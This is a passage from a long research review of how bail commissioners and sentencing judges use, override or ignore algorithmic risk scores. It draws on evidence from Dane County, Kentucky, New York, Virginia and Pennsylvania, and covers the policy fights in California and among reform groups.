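Commissioners who had the score agreed with about three-quarters of the recommendations, but they would have agreed with most of them without it. The score raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), an increase unlikely to be due to chance.

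*Man and machine*, a 2026 research review by Arthur Dyevre and Ahmad Shahvaroughi, gives 70 percent as the agreement rate for judges who received the recommendations, but by the trial's own counts that is the rate for hearings where the commissioner didn't have them.

The score changed who got cash bail more than how many people got it. Commissioners set cash bail in 25.2 percent of hearings without the score and 25.6 percent with it. When the tool recommended cash bail, they set it 43 percent of the time without the score and 52 percent with it. When the tool recommended a signature bond, they gave one 85 percent of the time without the score and 89 percent with it.

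The score affected some defendants more than others. Danser and colleagues found that among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of a new arrest, 45 percent got a signature bond when the commissioner had the score, compared with 58 percent when the commissioner did not. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference, rising from 19 to 30 percent of these cases, while the share with higher bail hardly changed.

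Defendants were arrested again in 28 percent of cases with the score and 27 percent without it, a difference that chance can explain. Violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail before trial and racial disparities also did not change significantly.

Danser and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations. The first is that the tool predicted poorly in Dane County, where defendants with high risk scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores. But this comparison covers only people who spent at least a day out of jail. If commissioners kept some of the riskiest defendants in jail, the tool would look less accurate than it was.

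Their other explanation is that bail rarely changes behavior. They estimate that the choice between a signature bond and a small cash bail matters for only about 5 percent of defendants, who would, for example, miss court on a signature bond but turn up if they had paid cash. If the score changes 6 decisions in 100, as in the trial, and the decision matters for 5 percent of those people, then about 3 cases in every 1,000 turn out differently. This is well below the one-point difference in new arrests that the researchers put down to chance.

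The trial could also have underestimated the score's influence. Commissioners who saw it in half their hearings may have learned to guess it in the rest. Ben-Michael and colleagues assumed that earlier hearings did not affect later ones in this way and analyzed only first arrests to make the assumption more plausible.

The county made the score routine without waiting for the results. In the December 2019 memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, county policy manager Clark-Bernhardt announced that the county would print the assessment for eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020. The final report came four years later. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*, which describes that report, still lists the assessment as a tool used in the county's release decisions. Commissioners may use the scores but don't have to follow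 the recommendations.

### Kentucky's rise in release and how it faded

Kentucky has data on far more cases than Dane County, but no randomization. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study covers about a million criminal cases from 2009 to 2016, both before and after June 2011, when the state began recommending release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

Judges responded at first. The Intercept (2020), reporting on Stevenson's study, found that the share of all defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, with a greater rise among low- and moderate-risk defendants. But by the beginning of 2016, more than half of the gain had disappeared. Stevenson told the magazine that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

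The effect on who left jail was smaller from the start. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac (2018) summarized Stevenson's findings in a brief for the American Constitution Society. They report that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63 to 67 percent. It would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation. Within a couple of years, the actual share had dropped below its level before the law.

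The gap between 13 points and 4 arises because money bail doesn't always keep people in jail. Suppose a judge switches 13 defendants from money bail to free release. If 9 of them would have found the money anyway, only 4 more people go home. The other 9 benefit only by keeping their money. Judges could also have set higher bail for the defendants they did not release for free, which would offset part of the gain. Many supporters of risk assessment wanted smaller jail populations, so the 4 points mattered more to them.

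Comparing periods can't by itself show that the law caused the change. Other parts of the law also affected arrests, and the state replaced its risk assessment tool in July 2013, while the gain was fading. The evidence that the law caused the initial rise is still fairly convincing, because Albright found a similar rise using a comparison group. The cause of the later decline is less certain.

That decline is hard to explain if a recommendation protects judges from blame. A judge could point to the recommendation in 2015 just as she could in 2011, so the protection should have lasted. The decline better fits the explanation that judges took a new legal command seriously at first and later learned that nothing happened when they ignored it. But judges might also have found, after a few arrests of people they had released, that the recommendation protected them less than they expected.

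By the end, judges usually overrode the recommendation. The median Kentucky judge released only 37 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, departing from the presumption about two-thirds of the time. In Albright's data, judges departed from it in about half of cases, but her study ends in June 2013, before most of the decline, and it averages over cases, whereas the median gives each judge equal weight regardless of caseload.

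Under the same statute, some Kentucky judges released more than 70 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring payment, while others released almost none that way. A defendant's chance of going home without paying therefore depended heavily on which judge handled the case.

Stevenson and Doleac contrast Kentucky with New Jersey, where jail populations fell steeply after the state adopted a risk assessment tool as part of a wider bail reform. They suggest that how judges are chosen helps explain the difference. Kentucky elects its judges, while New Jersey's governor appoints them, and the governors of the time supported the reform. This explanation is plausible, but New Jersey changed so much at once that the decline can't be attributed to either the tool or the appointment system.

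### New York City, Harris County and differences between judges

The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, a report from John Jay College, examined 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended to judges that defendants be released on recognizance, with no bail or conditions, in 88 percent of cases. A judge who released everyone on those terms would have matched the tool's recommendations at least 88 percent of the time without looking at them.

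Felony cases are a better test because judges are more reluctant to release those defendants without conditions. *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (Davis Vanguard, 2025), a news account of the John Jay research, reports that the tool recommended release on recognizance for nearly 80 percent of people charged with felonies. Judges followed that recommendation about half the time for nonviolent felonies and less than a third of the time for violent ones.

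Some of those departures were mild, since the recommendation was for release without conditions and a judge who released a defendant under supervision also departed from it. The tool estimates only whether a defendant will return to court, so a judge who worried about a violent charge may have been reacting to a danger it doesn't measure. That could explain the gap between violent and nonviolent cases, but it is a weaker justification for the gap, because New York law has long directed judges to set bail to bring defendants back to court rather than to protect the public.

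Judges in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, reportedly departed from up to 66 percent of their tool's recommendations. That is close to the rates for Kentucky's median judge and for violent felonies in New York. Each tool recommends release for a different share of defendants, so these rates are not a sound basis for ranking the three places by how much judges trust their tools.

In Dane County, by contrast, judges who departed from the tool were mostly more lenient than it recommended. In the hearings without the score, the commissioner disagreed with the tool's recommendation 284 times, and in 195 of those cases the tool recommended cash bail and the commissioner gave a signature bond. Making judges follow their tools more closely would therefore have released more people in New York and Kentucky, but required cash bail from more people in Dane County.

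In the RAND study *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) examined courts where judges were stricter than the tool. They found that 15 percent of judges followed release recommendations less than 40 percent of the time, while 22 percent followed them more than 70 percent of the time. Judges who departed from a recommendation often gave more weight than the tool did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. A judge's age, previous job and district helped predict how closely she followed the tool, but the researchers could not explain half of the variation with any factor they could observe.

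Judges with high rates of adherence to the tool released more than three times as many defendants as those with low rates. Yet defendants assigned to the two groups of judges reoffended at the same rate, and racial disparities in detention were smaller where adherence was higher. Anwar and colleagues conclude that if low-adherence judges followed the tool more often, more people could go home and disparities would shrink, without affecting public safety.

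This is encouraging evidence about release but weaker evidence about the tool. A judge follows a recommendation to release by releasing the defendant, so a judge who is lenient for her own reasons will automatically have a high adherence rate. The comparison is therefore largely between lenient and strict judges. It suggests that the strict judges were jailing many people unnecessarily, but they might have released a similar number by some other method with equally good results. The estimate also assumes that a strict judge who began to follow the tool would get the same results as a judge who already follows it.

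### Whether judges improve on the tool when they override it

A judge who overrides the score may be making a mistake or using information the tool doesn't have. To tell these apart, a researcher has to separate a judge's skill from her leniency. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang did this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

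For example, suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 70 miss court or are arrested again. If the algorithm had released the 70 defendants with the lowest scores, only 12 would have done so. The judge is therefore worse than the algorithm at picking whom to release. A more lenient judge releases 90 defendants, and 21 of them miss court or are arrested again. If 21 of the 90 defendants with the lowest scores would also have done so, this judge predicts as well as the algorithm but accepts more risk than the first judge.

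The algorithm's 70 would include people whom the judge jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved if released. Like Kleinberg's team in New York, they compared stricter and more lenient judges, which works because the courts assign cases almost at random. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, judges who release 60 percent see misconduct in 8 percent of those released. Judges who release 80 percent see it in 10 percent, and those who release 90 percent see it in 11 percent. If the trend continues, a judge who released the whole group would see misconduct in 12 percent, so that is the estimated rate for an algorithm that releases everyone below that score. The researchers repeated the calculation at many cut-offs to match the release rates of different judges.

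The judges in the study worked in a large mid-Atlantic city that adopted a pretrial tool earlier than most. Release rates fell sharply at the score where the tool's recommendation changed from release to detention, so the judges were clearly paying attention to it. But they also often overrode it, at both low and high scores.

About 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, their overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent, compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. Nearly 70 percent of judges could have done better by choosing their overrides with a coin flip. The roughly 10 percent of judges who beat the algorithm are a small group, since *Man and machine* reports 62 judges in the study.

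The skilled judges differed from the others in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. They overrode the score about as often, and for defendants who looked similar in the data. Less skilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little weight to aggravating facts that predict more. They set money bail more often, while the skilled judges more often ordered treatment or counseling. The less skilled judges also made most of the harsher decisions that Albright cites, which came after another defendant's violent arrest.

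In a survey by the researchers, the less skilled judges gave much more weight to demographic factors such as race when deciding on money bail. The skilled judges cared more about mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could pay. They were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. These patterns come from a handful of people, so a court can't use them to decide which of its judges to trust with overrides.

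The results depend on the estimate for jailed defendants and on the assumption that judges are trying only to prevent missed court dates and new arrests. Angelova and colleagues tested both and got similar results when they used other estimation methods, looked at each type of misconduct separately, or weighted misconduct by its cost to society.

In Dane County, by contrast, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the commissioners' decisions were more accurate than the tool's recommendations would have been if applied automatically. They also found that giving commissioners the score did not make their decisions more accurate.

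The trial's random assignment let researchers compare accuracy with and without the score, even though nobody can observe what people given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Suppose each half of the trial includes N defendants who would cause no trouble on a signature bond. If commissioners give signature bonds to 500 of them without the score and 510 with it, the number of unnecessary cash bails falls from N − 500 to N − 510, a drop of ten whatever N is. The opposite mistake, giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or is arrested again, shows up in the records. In the real data, neither kind of mistake changed significantly.

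The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues compared judges and the algorithm at the same release rate, while the Dane County analysis used the tool's recommendations without adjusting them. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while commissioners without the score set it in 25 percent. Only 5 percent of defendants in the data had a new violent arrest, so almost any rule that imposes more cash bail will impose more of it on people who would have committed no violence. The poor result may therefore be due as much to the threshold local officials chose for cash bail as to the tool's predictions. The predictions there also seem to have been weak, and the mid-Atlantic city used a different tool.

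Neither study supports a general rule that judges should follow the score or ignore it. If the mid-Atlantic results hold elsewhere, most judges would do better to override the score less often, but judges in Dane County who did so would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail.

### The size of the effect across studies

In *Man and machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk assessment tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They give most weight to the Dane County trial, which they describe as the first field experiment of its kind. They found no sign that judges rely too heavily on the tools, and they note that judges often override them in every place researchers have checked.

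Older research is a little more favorable to the tools. A 2019 analysis by the psychologist Jodi Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 observational studies of pretrial and later decisions. After courts adopted a tool, the odds of incarceration were 0.63 times the odds without one, and the odds of reoffending were 0.85 times. In a court that had been jailing 50 percent of defendants, the first figure would mean a drop to about 39 percent, which is larger than the review's description of "small" suggests. But Viljoen's team rated more than half of the studies at serious risk of bias and considered the evidence weak overall. Courts that adopt a tool often change other policies too, as Mecklenburg County did.

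"At most modest" fairly describes the average effect on bail, but the evidence comes from few places. The Dane County trial tested one tool, with one set of recommendations, in a county where commissioners already gave signature bonds to three quarters of defendants. Kentucky judges had more room to become lenient, since they had been granting release without money bail in only about a third of cases. Kentucky's early rise of 13 points suggests that a recommendation can have a larger effect when it differs more from what judges already do, at least for a while.

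An average can also hide effects in opposite directions. Dane County's overall use of cash bail hardly changed, but the score made people rated 5 for new arrest noticeably less likely to be released without paying, even though the commissioner was free to ignore it.

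## What sentencing judges do with the score

A sentencing judge has more reasons than a bail judge to disagree with a risk score, because she must also decide how much punishment the crime deserves. The fullest evidence on what sentencing judges do with scores comes from Virginia and from Pennsylvania, which introduced a tool in 2020.

### Who got an alternative sentence in Virginia

Virginia's worksheet recommends an alternative to the usual jail or prison term for offenders who score low enough. In *Assessing Risk* (2019), law professor Brandon Garrett and psychologist John Monahan used the state sentencing commission's data to see how often judges agreed with that recommendation. They report that 8,443 offenders were eligible for the worksheet in fiscal year 2016.

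| Result on the worksheet | Offenders | Got an alternative | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk, alternative recommended | 3,396 | 1,433 | 42% |
| Higher risk | 4,020 | 941 | 23% |
| No form in the commission's data | 1,027 | 408 | 40% |
| All eligible | 8,443 | 2,782 | 33% |

Low-risk offenders made up 46 percent of those with a form and 40 percent of everyone eligible. The worksheet recommended an alternative sentence only for these offenders. Judges gave one to 42 percent of them and to almost a quarter of the higher-risk offenders. Low scorers tend to have shorter records, and judges would probably have treated them more leniently anyway, so the 19-point gap doesn't measure the worksheet's influence.

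Offenders with no form received alternative sentences almost as often as those rated low risk. Commission staff have said that a form is less likely to exist when a plea deal specifies the sentence, so some of these offenders may have bargained for an alternative without anyone scoring them.

An alternative sentence can still include jail. Of the offenders who received one, 86 percent got supervised probation, 48 percent time in a local jail and 20 percent drug treatment in the community (one sentence can combine several). The jail terms were a year or less, while the median prison sentence for these crimes was 30 months.

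Among 99 judges, the share of low-risk offenders who got an alternative ranged from 7 to 85 percent. Part of that range is due to chance, because each judge had few cases. If those judges sentenced all 3,396 low-risk offenders, they averaged about 34 each, and their rates would probably have ranged from about 20 to 65 percent even if they had all been equally lenient. Rates across judicial circuits, which handle many more cases, ranged from 22 to 67 percent, so it clearly mattered where in Virginia an offender came to court.

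### What Virginia's judges think of the worksheet

Garrett and Monahan also mailed a survey to all 161 Virginia circuit judges between November 2017 and January 2018, and 85 replied. Eight in ten thought that sentences for drug and property offenders should take account of the risk of another crime, and the same share were familiar with the worksheet. About half said they always or almost always considered its results, and about a third said they usually did. About half relied equally on the worksheet and their own experience, while about a third relied mainly on experience.

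These answers are consistent with the sentencing data, because a judge can consider every recommendation and still reject most of them. But judges who ignore the tool may have been less likely to answer the survey, so the true share who consider it could be lower. Twelve percent were uncomfortable with using risk assessment at sentencing or preferred their own judgment. One of them compared using the worksheets to going to psychics and gave them very little attention.

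Many judges said they had nowhere to send people. Seven in ten rated local alternatives, such as outpatient drug programs, as less than adequate, and another 5 percent called them virtually nonexistent. Three-quarters said more programs would change their sentencing. One judge described a 13-week wait for a first mental health interview.

Garrett and Monahan checked this explanation against data from the 40 local boards that oversee public mental health and drug services. The likelihood of an alternative without jail rose from 44 percent in the areas with the fewest services to 71 percent in those with the most. These are probably shares of the offenders who got an alternative; they can't be shares of all low-risk offenders, since only 42 percent of that group got any alternative, with or without jail. If so, the result supports the claim that treatment places help keep people out of jail,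 but it doesn't explain why judges rejected so many recommendations.

The survey also asked about a rule, which Virginia doesn't have, requiring judges to give a written reason for denying an alternative to a low-risk offender. Six in ten expected the rule to increase the use of alternatives, but two-thirds opposed it. Several complained about the extra work, which one judge put at 3 to 10 minutes per sentencing. If most of these judges are right that the rule would change sentences, then judges reject the recommendation so often partly because they don't have to write down a reason.

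### How the worksheet changed sentences

Garrett and Monahan's data can't show what judges would have done without the worksheet. Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019) estimated this in two ways.

Stevenson and Doleac first compared offenders just below and just above the cut-off, as Albright did in Kentucky. The cover sheet that goes to the judge has a box labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment," and the person who fills in the form checks it if the score is low enough. Offenders who barely qualified for the check mark were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that anyone had adjusted the answers to move particular offenders across the cut-off. One of Virginia's pretrial officers described making such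 adjustments on a different form.

They then compared offenders who were eligible for the worksheet with those who weren't, before and after it went statewide in July 2002. Overall, eligible offenders were just as likely to be incarcerated as before, and for as long. But sentences became about 7 percent shorter for the fifth of offenders with the lowest predicted scores, and about 10 percent longer for the fifth with the highest.

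The worksheet could only lighten the recommended sentence, because an offender above the cut-off kept the ordinary recommendation. But when it didn't recommend an alternative to incarceration, judges seem to have taken that as a reason to be stricter. Suppose a judge used to give alternatives to 30 of every 100 eligible offenders. If she now gives them to five more people below the cut-off and five fewer above it, the total is still 30. One judge in the survey supported the tool because its purpose was to reduce incarceration and not to increase it, which accurately describes the recommendations but not what happened to high scorers.

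Judges may not have made all of these decisions themselves, because some plea deals specify the sentence. A judge can reject such a deal but must then hand the case to another judge. Prosecutors can see the worksheet during negotiations, so they were sometimes the ones who followed or disregarded the score.

### Why reoffending did not fall

Stevenson and Doleac found no reliable sign that reoffending fell, as it should have if courts were locking up fewer people who would have stayed out of trouble and more who would have committed crimes. In their main analysis, the share of offenders with a new felony conviction within three years rose by about one percentage point. They tried 15 other combinations of outcome, period and sample, and few gave a clear result. The most favorable suggested slightly fewer new charges over five to seven years, but sentences in that sample also seemed to be about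 4 percent longer, which would reduce crime by itself. In the published version (Stevenson and Doleac 2024), they again found no detectable gain in public safety, and incarceration did not drop.

Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient with young people. The 2002 worksheet gave 13 points for being under 30, compared with 9 for having been locked up as an adult five or more times. Yet judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to give an alternative sentence to someone under 23 than to an older offender with the same score and the same ordinary recommendation. The tool still raised young offenders' likelihood of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. If judges had followed it fully, the increase would have been about 15 points.

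Researchers who compare judges with algorithms usually count a decision like this as a prediction error. Stevenson and Doleac think it more likely that judges know young people reoffend more but consider them less to blame, a view with a long history in sentencing. The data can't show what any judge was thinking, but the pattern fits this explanation. Judges' reluctance to punish people for being young also limits what a more accurate tool could achieve, because age is one of the best predictors of crime.

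Incarceration seems to have prevented some crime among borderline offenders. Those just above the cut-off, who got longer sentences, were 8 percentage points less likely than those just below it to face a new felony charge within three years, and 6 points less likely within seven. This counts against another possible explanation, that jail makes people more likely to commit crimes later and so cancels out the benefit of locking up riskier offenders. It also counts against the argument that locking up lower-risk people makes them more likely to reoffend.

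Judges might also have learned little from the worksheet. The score accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in who reoffended, and a more complex model that Stevenson and Doleac built did little better. That figure understates the tool's usefulness, since even a useful score leaves most of the variation in a yes-or-no outcome unexplained. The tenth of offenders with the highest scores reoffended at a rate 14 percentage points above the tenth with the lowest. But judges could probably have guessed much of that difference from the criminal record.

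Statewide, the worksheet had no detectable effect on racial disparities, although the estimates can't rule out a moderate rise in sentence length for Black offenders. Among the half of judges who seemed to respond most to the cut-off, Black offenders' sentences became about 17 percent longer relative to white offenders'. Black offenders had higher scores on average, and judges were less likely to make an exception for a high-scoring Black offender than for a white one. Stevenson and Doleac treat the 17 percent figure only as a warning sign because their method of identifying the responsive judges was imprecise.

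Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders can only raise the recommended sentence, yet after the state adopted it, people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 24 percent shorter. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected lenient judges from blame, an explanation several judges had given them. This fits Albright's model. Better information can't easily explain the drop, because the tool only ranks offenders and doesn't estimate the probability of a new crime.

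### How the worksheet lost influence

The worksheet affected borderline offenders most in its first two years, fiscal years 2003 and 2004. In most later periods, Stevenson and Doleac couldn't distinguish its effect at the cut-off from zero. The share of low-risk offenders who got an alternative sentence gradually fell from 45 to 50 percent in the early years to 35 to 40 percent by 2017.

Judges may have paid attention at first because the tool was new and training reminded them of it, then found it didn't help. Kentucky's bail judges also drifted back toward their old habits within a few years, although the law there favored release more strongly.

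In 2017 and 2018, long after the worksheet's measurable influence on borderline cases had faded, about half of the judges who replied to the survey said they always or almost always considered it. They may have been telling the truth, since judges can evidently keep considering the score routinely after it has stopped changing many sentences.

### Pennsylvania's ten-year argument

In 2010, Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the state's sentencing commission to adopt a risk assessment tool but left judges a good deal of choice about using it. Under the law, which FindLaw reproduces, the commission "shall adopt" a tool, which "may be used" to help evaluate an offender's risk.

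The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) was its fifth published proposal in just over four years. From 2017 to 2019, the Commission received more than 100 public comments, most of them hostile. The AI Now Institute (2019), a technology research group, objected to several versions, as did a law center at New York University. Goldrosen and Strange (2025), in *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing*, identify the public's main concerns as procedural fairness, racial bias, gender discrimination and due process. Probation officers objected because the tool would create work for their offices without any money to pay for it.

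The commission asked a team of graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University to review the tool. They found that 48 percent of the people rated high risk did not reoffend, and recommended using only the low-risk category. The commission replied that the tool had correctly marked 77 percent of reoffenders as high risk. That figure doesn't describe the tool judges would have used, because it came from a table that divided the sample evenly into low and high risk, while the tool as then proposed put about 68 percent of offenders in a "typical" group between the two.

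The commission raised the cut-off for high risk, which shrank that group from about 16 percent of offenders to just under 5 percent. It also dropped a separate scale for violent and other crimes against people, because such crimes were rare and the scale produced too many false alarms. It kept gender as a factor, since removing it would have reduced the share of women rated low risk from 30.5 to 17.3 percent.

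The biggest change was to hide the score from judges. The commission had planned to give them a summary with each factor, the reoffending rate for people with the same score, and information about the tool's accuracy. The Pennsylvania Bar Association voted unanimously against the tool but pointed out that judges didn't need to see the score if the aim was to get them fuller reports on some offenders. The commission agreed, and in the final version the sentencing form shows only "Additional Information" if an offender is at low or high risk, and "NA" if the risk is typical. "Additional Information" is a suggestion that the judge order a presentence report, but she can't tell from it whether the risk is low or high.

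Even then, the commission was close to deadlock. WITF's *Almost 10 years in, Pa. commission struggles to agree on sentencing reforms* (2019) quoted the commission's vice-chair, State Representative Todd Stephens, complaining that "at some point you keep relitigating the same issues." Two weeks later the commission approved the tool 7 to 2, according to the Associated Press' *New risk-analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges* (2019). The two legislators who voted against it, Senator Sharif Street (2019) and Representative Joanna McClinton, promised to push to repeal the 2010 mandate.

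### A notation that few judges read

Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards*, courts "shall use" the tool from July 1, 2020, to identify cases that call for more information. The judge doesn't have to order that information, but she must consider it if she receives it. She must also record whether she received and considered it, though the rule sets no penalty if she did not.

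Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 people for *Ghosting the Machine*, including 15 judges in five counties. Only two judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall a case in which it had affected the decision to order a report. Several judges didn't know where the notation appeared on the form. One was so sure the county had no such tool that they phoned their supervising judge during the interview to check.

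About half of the judges worried that a formula would ignore a defendant's humanity, and one said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot." But most also wanted more data at sentencing, and some of the tool's critics were enthusiastic about other risk assessments. In some counties, presentence reports already included a more detailed assessment, which those judges preferred.

Pruss found three main causes in how the courts and the commission worked:

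- Judges already had settled habits about presentence reports. Some ordered one after every trial, some only in serious cases, and some almost never. In Philadelphia and Allegheny County, the reports often contained little that a judge couldn't learn by asking the defendant.
- The commission had removed the most controversial parts of the tool, including the risk information that might have interested judges. One judge wanted to see the math, and another would have preferred a plain "high, moderate, or low."
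- Judges had heard little about it. The commission planned six months of training from January 2020, and the pandemic disrupted it.

Ordering a report can also harm the defendant. The report may take 60 days or more, and a low-risk person facing a short sentence could spend that time in jail. One judge refused to keep people in jail for another eight weeks on a computer program's advice.

Fifteen judges are a small sample, and 71 others whom Pruss approached did not take part. But the judges who agreed to talk were probably more interested in the tool than most, so actual use is probably even lower. The commission's early analysis also found no change in how often judges ordered reports. Pruss concludes that states should abolish such tools because they use up resources without showing results. Her evidence supports this for Pennsylvania's tool as it stood, but because judges don't read its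 notation, the evidence doesn't show what would happen if they read a fuller one.

The tool was still official in September 2026, when the commission's website described it as in effect since July 2020. The mandate is also still in the 2026 Pennsylvania Statutes, under *Adoption of risk assessment instrument*. The commission has published a revalidation of the tool.

### Ignoring a score without penalty

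Both states require a risk assessment by rule, but neither penalizes a judge who disregards the result. Stevenson and Doleac note that Virginia's legislature, which appoints the state's judges, has formally considered their compliance with the sentencing guidelines at reappointment since 2009. But rejecting a low-risk recommendation doesn't count as noncompliance, so a judge who rejects every one can still have a perfect compliance record.

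Judges in Virginia and Pennsylvania disregard the tools in different ways. Most of those who answered Virginia's survey knew the worksheet and said they considered it, but judges there often chose a sentence other than the one it recommended. Most of the judges Pruss met in Pennsylvania didn't look at the tool's notation. Adding treatment places or requiring judges to give reasons might change sentences in Virginia. In Pennsylvania, the same requirement might make judges notice the tool, but it wouldn't make the reports the tool recommends more useful to them.

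Virginia judges declined to follow the score for most low-risk offenders in 2016, so doing so is not unusual there. Pennsylvania judges seem to rarely even consider the score. Scoring isn't quite automatic in Virginia, since forms were missing for one in eight eligible offenders.

These two states may not represent courts with stricter rules. In 2019, Stevenson and Doleac counted 28 states that used risk tools at sentencing and at least seven more where some counties did. Few of these states have comparable research. Steven Chanenson and Jordan Hyatt surveyed a non-representative sample of 137 judges in 37 states. Most supported some use of risk assessment at sentencing, but many thought their own judgment was more accurate. The judges were also more willing to use a score to release low-risk people than to imprison high-risk ones, while in Virginia the worksheet made some sentences more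 lenient and others harsher.

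## How tools have been rejected, weakened or made binding

Pennsylvania's sentencing commission kept its tool but removed the information judges were most likely to use. Other changes since 2018 have been larger. California's voters voted against requiring risk assessment before trial, and Louisiana made a low risk level a condition of parole.

### California's voters reject a statewide requirement

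In 2018, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 10, which would have replaced money bail with risk assessment. State Senator Robert Hertzberg introduced the bill in December 2016, but Courthouse News reported that he added court-run assessment tools only in amendments shortly before it passed. The same amendments removed pretrial release for people deemed a high risk to public safety.

The bill (LegiScan, *CA SB10*) would have required local staff to assess people arrested and detained from October 1, 2019. According to the ABA Journal's *California ends financial bail in favor of pretrial risk assessments*, most people charged with misdemeanors would have left jail within 12 hours without a score. Staff would have sorted everyone else into low, medium and high risk, and released the low-risk group on their own recognizance. People accused of less serious felonies could have argued for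 release before a judge, who would have used the score as advice.

The law never took effect. KQED's *Voters Reject Proposition 25, Preserving Cash Bail in California* explains that bail companies gathered enough signatures to force a referendum, which put the law on hold. In November 2020, 56 percent of voters rejected the law, according to *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020), a post by EPIC, a privacy research group that is critical of the tools.

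The law's opponents had little in common. The bail industry, which was trying to stay in business, and allied law enforcement groups argued that the state could reform the existing system instead, Local News Matters reported. The three California affiliates of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had opposed the bill in 2018 and called for legislation to "address racial bias in risk assessment tools," according to the election reference site Ballotpedia's *California Elimination of Cash Bail Referendum (2020)*. But the head of the northern affiliate, Abdi Soltani, refused to help bail companies overturn the law and said they only wanted "to protect their bottom line." The president of the NAACP's state conference and the head of a crime victims' group signed the official ballot argument against the law.

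Supporters, including a county district attorney and a mental health organization, wrote in the California Secretary of State's *Argument in Favor of Proposition 25* that money bail frees rich people accused of serious violence and jails poor people accused of minor crimes. Shortly before the vote, the California Policy Lab's *Proposition 25’s Predicted Impact in San Francisco and Sonoma Counties* (2020) predicted that more people would be released before their first hearing under the law.

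Voters had to accept or reject two changes together: the end of money bail and the use of risk scores. People who wanted to keep money bail and people who distrusted algorithms would both have voted no. Others may have objected to the cost, estimated in the official summary at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The result therefore doesn't measure how many Californians opposed risk scores.

The defeat of Proposition 25 also didn't remove the scores. VentureBeat's *Californians reject Prop 25 push to replace cash bail with algorithms* noted that numerous California counties were already using risk assessment tools. By October 2025, at least 35 had the Public Safety Assessment. The referendum blocked a statewide requirement to use the tools but left each county free to adopt one. The bail industry got the result it wanted, while civil rights groups that opposed both money bail and risk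 scores were left with both.

### A leading supporter changes its mind

The Pretrial Justice Institute, an advocacy group, spent years promoting risk assessment tools. In the Wired article *Algorithms Were Supposed to Fix the Bail System. They Haven't*, Simonite (2020) credits the group with helping to spread the tools to most states and persuade New Jersey to adopt one.

On February 7, 2020, the Pretrial Justice Institute withdrew its support for pretrial risk assessment tools. Its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020) explains that a year of study and listening had convinced its staff that there is "no pretrial justice without racial justice." The institute said the tools could "no longer be a part of our solution," as quoted in The Appeal's *Criminal Justice Group Drops Support for Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools*. The statement applied to every tool, whatever its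 brand or scientific basis, because all of them are built on data that reflect structural racism.

In November 2020, a longer paper from the Pretrial Justice Institute, *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, added an argument about accuracy. It objected that the tools label people risky even when they are likely to succeed. This objection is well supported, since more than nine in ten of the Kentucky defendants with a violence flag had no new arrest for a violent crime. The paper also called the scores "very weak guesses about the future," which goes too far if it means that the tools predict nothing, because most of them rank people better than chance.

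The researchers Martha Minow, Jonathan Zittrain and John Bowers raised similar concerns in a 2019 statement, *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns*. Pretrial agencies, which run the tools, disagree. *Pretrial Assessments* (2024), a research summary by the National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies, reports that most studies found no bias or disparities in the tools. But studies that rely on recorded arrests can't be used to test the institute's complaint about skewed data.

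In 2019, national public defense groups accepted that a tool might help replace money bail in some places and be unnecessary in others. They wanted local defenders and affected communities to decide whether to use one.

The bail industry quickly used its opponents' arguments against risk assessment tools. *Studying the Risk Assessment Tool* (2020), a post on what appears to be a Texas bail bondsmen's blog, promoted a pamphlet that cited more than 100 civil rights groups and warned that algorithms could amplify social inequity. An update added the Pretrial Justice Institute's reversal to the list. The institute wanted fewer unconvicted people in jail, while the bondsmen's business depends on courts requiring money for release.

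The institute's change of mind didn't require any court to stop scoring defendants. New Jersey, which had adopted a tool partly on the institute's advice, was still using the Public Safety Assessment in July 2026.

Court systems that adopted a tool and then gave up scoring altogether are hard to find. Marathon County stopped using COMPAS in 2016 but meant to do so only until the *Loomis* ruling, and Kentucky replaced one score with another when it switched to the Public Safety Assessment in 2013. Departures may be more common than these cases suggest, because a county that adopted a tool without legislation can drop it the same way, and lists of users may not be updated when it does.

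### Scores that bind prisons and parole boards

The strictest recent laws apply after sentencing. They bind prison and parole authorities and don't require trial judges to follow a score.

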